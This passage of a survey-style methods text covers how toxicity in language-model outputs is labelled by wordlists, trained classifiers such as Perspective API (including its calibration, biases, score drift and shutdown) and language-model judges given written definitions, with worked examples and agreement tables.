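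The main drawback is that a list cannot take context into account. Of the seven difficult cases in the previous section, a list containing "crap", "idiot", "stupid" and the reclaimed slur would flag the friendly swearing, the quoted insult, the counterspeech and the greeting between friends, but not the polite claim that women are not suited to running companies.

Harmless matches are very common with the broader lists. Schouten and colleagues ran each list over texts that human raters had judged non-toxic. Their results imply the following shares of non-toxic texts with at least one match:

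| List | News comments | Posts from Twitter and Gab |
|---|---|---|
| HurtLex, conservative | 80% | 86% |
| HurtLex, inclusive | 94% | 97% |
| Wiegand, base | 42% | 63% |
| Wiegand, expanded | 78% | 84% |
| Learned from the same source | 41% | 88% |

The team had tuned the learned lists to find toxic words in comments already known to be toxic, so a stricter threshold would probably have produced fewer false alarms. But an evaluator who labelled every match with the inclusive version of HurtLex as toxic would label nearly everything toxic. A suppression method could then remove every insult and barely change the score.

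The amount of toxicity the lists miss is harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on a second measure that also makes mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two wordlists and two classifiers over sentences from the web. All four left 257,210 sentences unflagged, but a guardrail model put 2,948 of these in its category for toxic or demeaning text. Some of these are probably false alarms, since two students who read a sample of the team's sentences would have kept most of what guardrails flagged.

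Deleting the listed words can also leave hostility behind. El Attar and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite toxic comments politely, with and without telling it which listed words to remove. When the model was given the words, its rewrites kept more of the original meaning, but their average non-toxicity score from a classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The score probably fell because the model removed the words and left the rest of the insult alone. The older GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 0.59 to 0.75, perhaps because it had left many of the words in when it wasn't told which ones to remove.

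### What Shutterstock's list removed from C4

The best-known large-scale test of a wordlist came from building the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web pages from April 2019 on which Google trained its T5 model. To remove offensive language, its makers deleted every page that contained any word on Shutterstock's list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step.

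The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8 percent, but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21 percent. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Labelling by wordlist can make a suppression method appear to reduce toxicity when it only shortens the model's output, because longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 1,000 were on the list and matches occurred independently, 2 percent of 20-word continuations would contain a match, compared with 39 percent of 500-word answers.

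Much of what the list removed from C4 was neither abusive nor pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The team read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

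The list also removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32 percent of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain because the dialect model was trained on tweets, and swearing may have affected how it classified a page. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists to filter web text. Some later projects have used them more narrowly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), for example, describes scoring web addresses by the words in them, weighted by severity.

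Newer studies show that the choice of list affects how much text is removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied two lists to web sentences that named real people. Shutterstock's list removed 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men and 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women. A list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs, derived from the HateBase database, removed 0.4 and 0.5 percent respectively. Part of the gap between men and women comes from sexual vocabulary. Across the lists and classifiers in the study, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor.

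The choice of list can reverse which group appears to attract more toxic text. Stranisci and colleagues looked only at sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged, so their percentages are far higher than they would be in ordinary text. Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The HateBase list, which has no vocabulary specific to transgender people, flagged 3.5 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people.

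The two students in that study would have kept 88.5 percent of what the four filters flagged. This is good evidence that people and filters often disagree, but it cannot be used as an error rate for either wordlist. The team chose the 500 sentences partly because the systems disagreed about them, and the students decided whether to remove each sentence, weighing the harm of losing it, not whether it was toxic.

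### Checking a wordlist before using it

An evaluator should first count how many matches each entry produces, since a few entries can account for most of the total. Stranisci and Hardmeier published the five most frequent matches for each of their lists. The top five for HateBase included "married to" and "of white", which are harmless in most sentences. The top five for Shutterstock included "dick", and some of those matches were probably men called Dick, since all the sentences named a person. Deleting one bad entry or making it case-sensitive can change the result more than adding a hundred rare insults.

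The next check is to read a sample of the outputs that the list flagged and a sample of those it passed, preferably without knowing which is which. Suppose a list flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. The evaluator reads 50 of the flagged outputs and finds 35 toxic, which suggests that about 70 of the 100 are toxic. The evaluator then reads 200 of the other 900 and finds four toxic, which suggests that the list missed about 18. The estimated total of 88 is close to the list's count of 100, but only because the 18 missed outputs partly offset the 30 wrongly flagged ones. The number of missed outputs is also very uncertain. Since the estimate rests on four cases in 200, the true number could plausibly be from 7 to 45. Evaluators should repeat the check on outputs produced with suppression, because the method may have changed which errors the list makes.

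A third check is necessary when the suppression method also uses a wordlist. If the same list is used for filtering and testing, the toxic count will fall to about zero even if the model replaces every banned insult with one that isn't on the list. The evaluator can avoid this by randomly splitting the list in two and using one half for the filter and the other for the test. Related forms such as "idiot" and "idiotic" should stay in the same half so that the filter isn't built from variants of the test words.

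For example, suppose 60 outputs contain a word from the first half of the list without the filter, and 50 others contain a word from the second. With the filter, the numbers are 0 and 48. Measured on the full list, toxic outputs fall by 56 percent, from 110 to 48. Measured on only the second half, which the filter did not use, they fall by 4 percent.

### Claims that a wordlist can support

A wordlist is the right measure when the rule is about words. If the operator of a children's reading app forbids 40 words, the operator just needs to know what share of outputs contain at least one of them, and a classifier would only add errors. A list of swear words can also support a claim that a model swears less, if the evaluator has removed entries with common innocent meanings.

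A wordlist only partly covers PAN's definition of toxicity. It can find the obviously rude words that the definition requires, but someone still has to check that the sentence also has neutral content. Under Jigsaw's definition, a fall in listed words shows only that one sign of toxicity has become rarer. A model that has stopped writing "you idiot" may now write "you've never had an original thought in your life", an insult that no list of single words will find.

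## Labelling by trained classifier

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, so it can flag an insult that contains no listed word. Perspective API, long the usual choice in research, is a web service that Jigsaw runs. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, is a family of models that researchers can download and run themselves.

### From votes to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructed how Jigsaw made the labels for Perspective's main model. At least ten paid online workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their ratings into one label. A different pool of workers might have produced different labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+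 people and young adults were more likely than others to flag a random comment.

To learn from the labels, a classifier first turns each text into numbers. Perspective's earlier models gave each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model that reads the bytes in which a computer stores the text. It handled disguised spellings better than the older model, though its accuracy still fell as the number of disguised letters rose.

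A neural network combines the numbers for a text into a single number, z, and a function called the sigmoid squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. During training, a program compares the score with a target, y, which comes from the raters, and computes a penalty:

penalty = −[y × ln(score) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − score)]

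For a comment labelled toxic (y = 1), the penalty is 0.22 if the score is 0.8 and 1.61 if the score is 0.2. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty over the training comments.

The scores the classifier learns to give depend on how the developer turned votes into targets. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the target y is 1 under a majority vote, or 0.6 if the developer uses the share of toxic votes. The penalty is smallest when the score equals the target, so a perfectly trained classifier would return 1 under the majority rule and 0.6 under the share rule.

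Jigsaw then adjusts the raw scores with isotonic regression. Using a set of labelled texts, this method replaces each raw score with the share of toxic texts among those with similar raw scores, without reversing the order of any two scores. If 30 percent of the texts with raw scores around 0.6 are toxic, 0.6 becomes 0.3.

### Why agreement between Perspective and Detoxify proves little

Detoxify's training labels come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If Jigsaw's raters tended to misread a certain kind of comment, both classifiers probably learned the same mistake.

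When two classifiers share errors learned from the same training labels, they can agree more often while the labels they agree on become less reliable. Suppose each classifier mislabels 10 of 100 texts. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one text and both right on about 81, so they agree on about 82 texts and about 1 percent of the agreed labels are wrong. If eight of each classifier's ten errors instead come from shared training labels, they are both wrong on those eight texts and both right on 88. They then agree on 96 texts, but about 8 percent of the agreed labels are wrong.

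Saglam and Kalogerias's check with Detoxify therefore rules out quirks of Perspective's network as the cause of their result, but it doesn't rule out errors in Jigsaw's labels.

Having people read the outputs afresh provides better evidence, and Gehman and colleagues did so on a small scale. Three of the team judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of the documents and 80 percent of the GPT-2 texts. With samples this small, the eight-point gap could be chance, but the correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 for the documents to 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts, which is harder to dismiss. Tests of suppression methods apply Perspective to machine-written text, although Jigsaw built it for comments written by people.

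### What a score of 0.9 means

Rieder and Skop explain that a score does not measure severity, so a text scored 0.9 is not necessarily more abusive than one scored 0.6. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat that some readers miss.

A score is commonly read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues adopted this reading because Jigsaw calibrates the scores, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, still describes them this way. In a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, a user quotes Jigsaw's explanation that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. A reply describes Detoxify's scores as the same kind of probability.

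Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading. They report that Jigsaw normalizes its scores against a set of texts that is half toxic, a far higher share than in almost any real collection. A probability calibrated on such a set is too high for ordinary text.

For example, suppose a calibration set has 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic texts, and 100 of these 2,000 texts score about 0.9. If the scores are well calibrated, 90 of the 100 are toxic and 10 are not, so 9 percent of the toxic texts and 1 percent of the non-toxic texts receive this score. Suppose a model then produces 2,000 outputs, of which 5 percent are toxic. At the same rates, 9 of the 100 toxic outputs and 19 of the 1,900 non-toxic outputs score about 0.9. Of the 28 outputs with this score, 9 are therefore toxic, or 32 percent.

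The general formula, for a score s in a collection where a share q of the texts is toxic, is:

probability = s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

| Score | 5% of texts toxic | 20% toxic | 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 83% | 95% |

A text that scores 0.5, the usual threshold in tests with RealToxicityPrompts, is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random from the collection. If 5 percent of the texts are toxic, a text must score above 0.95 to be more likely toxic than not.

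The formula assumes that the two collections differ only in their share of toxic texts. Model outputs also differ from online comments in style and subject, so an evaluator who needs the real probability has to measure it.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's scores with human labels for tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They sampled 1,000 tweets evenly across Perspective's scale, 50 from each band of 0.05, and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's definition. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic, but individual annotators labelled between 12 and 103 as toxic. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 20 percent chance of being labelled toxic by majority vote.

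The formula gives nearly the same figure, 21 percent, for a collection in which a tenth of the texts are toxic. The gap could therefore be due to Jigsaw's set being half toxic. It could also be due to the annotators having a stricter threshold for calling a text toxic than Jigsaw's raters. Vidgen and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A classifier's scores can thus be good evidence that one set of outputs is more toxic than another, even if they don't reliably show what percentage of a model's outputs are toxic.

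Evaluators can correct the classifier's score scale themselves. Vidgen and colleagues recommend sampling texts evenly across the range of scores, having people label them under the original instructions, and fitting a curve that converts scores to probabilities. On held-out tweets, this reduced the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) from 0.25 to 0.06. Evaluators testing a suppression method need separate curves for outputs with and without suppression, because a method that works changes the share of toxic texts.

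### Known errors

The best-documented error is false positives on identity terms. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council give toxicity scores from a model trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. People often attack these groups online, so the terms appear in a large share of the toxic training comments, and the model learned to treat the terms themselves as evidence of toxicity.

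Jigsaw tried to remedy this by adding harmless sentences containing the same terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. To check for bias, its researchers insert terms from a list of 51 into toxic and non-toxic template sentences and compare the scores. Rieder and Skop note that the remedy works for the terms on the list, which leaves open the question of who chooses them.

The newer model from Lees and colleagues did not work equally well across languages and identity groups. They tested it on mixtures of harmless sentences that mention a group and toxic sentences that do not. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the AUC on these mixtures was 0.5 or lower, which means the model ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one at most half the time. In English, after extra training on Civil Comments, the smaller version of the model labelled 94.2 percent of comments correctly overall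 but only 82.6 percent in the lowest-scoring of eight identity groups.

Perspective also flags African American English too often, according to studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Outsiders can measure this bias but cannot trace it to the raters, the instructions or the data, because Jigsaw never documented in enough detail who the raters were or which texts they saw.

Classifiers can also mislabel sentences that condemn hate speech. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports a test by academics in Britain and the Netherlands, in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6 to 18.4 percent of denunciations that quoted or referred to hate speech. It also detected 66 percent of hateful sentences that used a slur. The test measured whether Perspective could identify hateful sentences, and hate is a narrower category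 than toxicity. A sentence wrongly flagged as hateful can still be correctly labelled toxic under a definition that counts any rude word, as PAN's does.

Classifiers do worst when hostility is polite. Lees and colleagues trained several models further on examples of covert toxicity, such as microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). The best of these models had an AUC of 0.607, and an older classifier had 0.520. A suppression method that turns open insults into condescension will therefore score better than it should. Political rudeness is also hard to detect. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts found, and equals 0.33 when both are one-third.

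Performance also varies by language. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, but English dominates the 38 million records on which Lees and colleagues trained the newer model. The larger version went into service for ten new languages in December 2021 and reached an AUC of 0.974 in Chinese but 0.819 in Indonesian. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite evidence that German text scores higher than comparable text in other languages. If a model's output scores as less toxic in Hindi than in German after suppression, the classifier may be the reason.

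Perspective also has a length limit, which its published documentation omits. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text. This hardly matters for the 20-token continuations in the standard test, but it would leave more than two-thirds of a 300-word chatbot answer (about 1,800 characters) unscored. A suppression method that made the model write a polite paragraph before the same abuse could bring the measured toxicity rate close to zero. Evaluators can avoid this by cutting long answers into pieces and scoring each one, as long as they treat both sets of outputs the same way.

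### A measure that changes without notice

Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, and users cannot call an older version. The company announces updates on a mailing list but has said that it cannot report every one and that scores may change without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service.

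They began with RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. Of its 21,744 toxic prompts, about 10,300 were no longer toxic in February 2023, while 232 prompts had moved the other way. That left 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49 percent drop, though their own counts give 46 percent. The full sentences, which Gehman and colleagues had chosen to fill four score ranges equally, were now very uneven:

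| Score range | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Many of the largest drops in score corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The largest rises were mostly for prompts with swear words inside longer words. The score for a remark about "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, although the remark attacks nobody. These are the most extreme cases, so they do not show whether the typical change was an improvement.

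The drift also changed the apparent toxicity of language models. In a summary of the study under the same title, Pozzobon (2023) gives the example of GPT-3's continuations of toxic prompts. The highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, was 0.75 when Gehman and colleagues published it and 0.62 when Pozzobon's team rescored the same texts. A researcher who scored a new method after the drift and compared the result with the published 0.75 could have reported a 17 percent reduction even if the method had no effect.

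Rescoring only the outputs creates another mismatch, because the prompts keep their 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic again, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the prompts still labelled toxic in 2023 were the more abusive ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in November 2022. It had tested 37 language models by the time of the study. HELM scored each model's outputs when it added the model and kept that score. In April 2023 the team rescored all the outputs so that the scores were comparable, and the ranking by share of toxic outputs changed in 24 places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

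Changes in rank make the effect look larger than it was. Only 13 models' scores changed, and after rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose 12 places because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1 percent but dropped three places as others passed it. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

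The scores of suppression methods also changed. UDDIA, which adjusts a model while it writes, had an average highest score of 33.2 percent in its published results. A few months later, the same outputs scored 23.6 percent. Most of the other methods' scores fell too, but by different amounts, so UDDIA compared less well with its rivals than in the original paper, while DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text, compared better.

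Two teams can also get different scores from the same version of Perspective, because it returns a score for the whole text and separate scores for sections of it. Gehman and colleagues used the whole-text score, while HELM used the score for the first section. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore warn against comparing HELM's figures with results from the standard test.

The main advice is to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time and to publish the outputs with their scores and the scoring date. A benchmark that keeps adding models should also keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore them with each addition. If the control scores have changed, the older outputs need rescoring.

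### The closure of Perspective

That advice will work only until 31 December 2026, when Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives this date and explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 18 critiqued it. One person sorted the papers and then compared the results with labels from a language model. The two sets of labels matched on 97 percent of decisions about whether to include a paper but on only 80 percent of the categories, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown.

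Hartmann and colleagues preserved what they could by running 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through Perspective between May and August 2026 and releasing scores for 5.9 million texts. The release contains scores, dates and record numbers, but users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets. Because Perspective reports no version number, nobody can rule out that the model changed during those three months.

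The archive lets researchers compare a replacement classifier with Perspective on the same texts. It contains no scores for the outputs of a new suppression method, because those texts did not exist when Perspective was running. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison. For new tests, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights.

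### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a replacement. Five are technical:

- a fixed version that researchers can cite
- a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying
- room for information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation
- scores that reflect how far people agree
- separate results for every language

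The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of the systems it evaluates, open to outside inspection, defined with the people whom abuse affects, continuously audited, and funded by several institutions.

A fixed version would have prevented the drift that Pozzobon and colleagues found, and it requires few resources. Other requirements are harder to meet together. A tool with information about the speaker could tell a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it would also have to handle personal data about people who are often already targets. Separate validation for 18 languages needs funding for longer than most research grants last. Hartmann and colleagues identified both problems but did not solve them, and they did not build or test a successor.

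They also warn that their criticism does not prove that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published its model descriptions, some training data and its own bias tests, which gave critics far more material to examine than closed systems do. In one comparison they cite, Perspective was poor at detecting hate speech in real-world posts but still beat the academic models.

Jigsaw will not help users move to another service and did not name a successor in its notice. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, so its scores could drift as Perspective's did. Evaluators can avoid that problem by using Detoxify and archiving its weights. However, Detoxify covers only seven languages, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

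Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reports that ROOST, an initiative for open-source safety software, launched with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. The model collection described on the page for ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* includes Shieldstral, a newer safety classifier from the French company Mistral with three billion parameters and downloadable weights. An evaluator could keep one version of it indefinitely, but would have to check it against human labels before treating its scores as a measure of toxicity.

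Many users will probably move to general language models instead. Staff at the forum-software company Discourse already recommend this on its *Google Perspective API* page. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models built to screen text, also take a written policy along with each text, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic.

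## Labelling by a language model given a written definition

A general language model can label text as toxic without training on labelled comments, because the evaluator writes the definition into the prompt. Researchers call a model used this way a judge model. The evaluator can change what counts as toxic by editing that definition, whereas a classifier would need to be retrained on new labels. But the label also depends on which judge model is used and on the idea of toxicity it learned in training.

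### From definition to label

The prompt contains the definition of toxicity, the text to be labelled and the permitted answers. If the definition depends on context, the evaluator also includes the words that the tested model was continuing. A program sends the labelling model one prompt per output and reads the label from the reply.

In the simplest format, the judge answers with a single character. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives the judge a definition and a text, and the judge answers 1 if the text is hate speech and 0 if it is not. A prompt in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) covers both offensive language and hate speech, with a separate code for each answer. In its example, a tweet that celebrates a new apartment with a swear word is offensive but not hate speech.

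Other answer formats allow for uncertainty or degree. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) allows the answer "indeterminate" when a text lacks information that the definition requires. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used the four-level question that human raters of news comments had answered, as well as a rating from 0 to 100. Researchers must still choose a threshold to count toxic outputs from a rating.

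Language models used as judges do not always reply in the requested format. de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, in *RTP-LX*, wrote a parser to handle replies that began with phrases such as "One possible answer is". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, asked for a fixed data format and got valid labels for all but two of about 336,000 Reddit posts.

### One text under two definitions

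Suppose the tested model continues "The new parking rules are" with "bloody stupid, and nobody asked for them". An evaluator could send a judge either of these prompts:

> Definition: a text is toxic if it contains a rude or obscene word, whatever its target. Text: "bloody stupid, and nobody asked for them". Answer 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic.

> Definition: a text is toxic if it insults a person or a group of people. Text: "bloody stupid, and nobody asked for them". Answer 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic.

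A judge that follows the definitions should answer 1 to the first prompt and 0 to the second. Readers can see from the prompts why the labels differ, whereas two classifiers that disagreed about the same text would give only two different scores.

The second definition still has a gap, because a judge might label the text an insult to whoever wrote the parking rules. The evaluator could add a boundary rule: "Criticism of a rule or product does not count as an insult to the people behind it." Judges can still get such cases wrong. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judges to treat criticism of AI systems and companies as non-toxic unless it became rude or insulting. Their best judge wrongly flagged 32 posts, 13 of which criticized AI products or companies with profanity or strong words.

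### How much the definition changes the labels

A language model could apply its existing concept of toxicity instead of the definition it is given. Mamaev and colleagues tested for this by having three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including hate speech, terrorism and fake news. They also reworded some of the definitions without changing the rules. If a model follows the definition, changing the rules should change more labels than changing the wording.

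Switching between competing definitions changed 2.9 to 61.0 percent of labels on average, while rewording a definition changed 1.4 to 22.2 percent. Switching had a larger effect than rewording for every concept and model, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

A new definition had the smallest effect for hate speech, where it changed 2.9 percent of the labels, or about 17 of 600. The 600 texts were a random sample from Civil Comments, where most comments are harmless under any definition. Human raters called 7.6 percent of Yue's much larger sample from the same collection toxic, which would be about 46 comments in 600. Changing 17 labels could therefore alter a measured rate considerably.

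The largest figure, 61.0 percent, is misleading in the other direction. It came from Claude Sonnet 5 labelling fake news. The texts were single sentences and lacked the facts about the news outlet that some definitions require. With most of those definitions, the model gave nearly every text the same label. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity could cause a similar problem because it depends on whether people would leave the discussion, which a 20-token continuation does not show.

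*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) also found little disagreement about hate speech. GPT-5.4 applied six definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful requests. Depending on which two definitions were compared, hate speech labels differed in 0.3% to 2.0% of conversations, and non-violent crime labels in 20.9% to 58.7%. Harassment fell in between. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so there may have been few cases to disagree about.

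A language model given a dataset's definition of toxicity can find more of the toxic texts than a classifier built for a different definition. In *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?*, Koh, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the definition behind each of two datasets and compared its labels with those of the classifier Perspective. The first dataset defined toxicity as profanity, and GPT-4 found 85.6 percent of the toxic texts while Perspective found 94.4 percent. The second also counted remarks such as "I don't have any regard for safety", and there GPT-4 found 58.8 percent and Perspective 21.2 percent. Perspective was not built to detect disregard for safety, so its low score there is mostly due to the mismatch in definitions.

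In nearly all of Koh and colleagues' comparisons, language-model judges did better with a definition than without one. The models are old, but the finding fits newer evidence that the definition in the prompt affects how judges label text.

### General models and guard models

Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take a written policy in the prompt, but they give narrower answers than a general model does. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category violated, while ShieldGemma answers whether the text breaks the policy. These answers are easy to parse. A general model can follow a longer rubric with grades and exceptions, but it may answer in an unexpected form.

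de Wynter and colleagues compared an early Llama Guard with nine general models in May 2024. They had native speakers adapt about 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts into 27 other languages and add prompts about local sensitivities. People then rated everything for toxicity and seven narrower harms.

On the toxic prompts, Llama Guard matched the human labels exactly more often than any other language model. But it ranked almost last on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large errors more than small ones. A judge that gives the most common label nearly every time can produce both results. Llama Guard also flagged almost no harmless text, but this is easy for a judge that rarely flags anything.

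GPT-4 Turbo had the highest weighted kappa of the ten models, but it fell short of the agreement between people. All the models labelled insults, violence and sexual content better than microaggressions and bias. On three-point scales, they tended to skip the middle grade, which covered harm that depends on context. The ranking is a poor guide to current models because these date from 2024 and the early Llama Guard was probably meant for English only.

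### Agreement with people

Zhang and colleagues recently compared eight general models. Three researchers first labelled 766 Reddit posts about AI using Perspective's definition of toxicity, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They marked 112 posts (15 percent) as toxic. The models received the same definition and boundary rules, and each model labelled every post once.

In the table, precision is the share of a judge's flagged posts that people also called toxic, and recall is the share of the posts people called toxic that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

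| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Posts flagged, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 17% |
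| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% |

The judges' accuracy differs by only seven points, but the toxicity rate they would report ranges from 8 to 29 percent. Accuracy doesn't show this difference well because most posts are harmless, so a program that called every post non-toxic would be right 85 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

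GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with people on 56 of the 766 posts, a rate of 0.073. Given how often the model and the people each used the toxic label, they would disagree at a rate of 0.257 by chance. Kappa is therefore 1 − (0.073 / 0.257) = 0.72. The program that never flagged anything would get a kappa of 0.

On the half of the sample that came from communities arguing about AI, kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 before they discussed their labels. The best judge's kappa of 0.72 is within that range, but it was measured on the whole sample and against labels that the researchers had already settled. GPT-5.4-mini missed 24 toxic posts. Ten of these used sarcasm or mild derision, which both judges and classifiers detect less reliably than open abuse.

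*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* instead asks judges whether a toxic sentence or its polite rewrite is more toxic, or neither. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) used toxic sentences in nine languages and rewrites by 20 systems from a TextDetox competition. Native speakers had already compared the pairs. Six judge models did the same, and the team measured how closely their answers followed the native speakers' with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

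GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which a score based on a trained classifier beat every judge. But on a second dataset, which was only in Russian, the classifier-based score beat both judges tested, which is a reason not to choose a measure based on a single dataset.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest correlation in five languages after further training on human ratings. It was trained on rewrites from 14 systems and tested on rewrites from the other six. All the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so the training data included the toxic originals used in the test, which may have raised the model's correlation.

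The prompt in this study gave three examples but no definition of toxicity. The results show how well the models' default notions of toxicity match those of native speakers, but not how well the same models would follow a definition that differs from common usage.

### Wording and model versions

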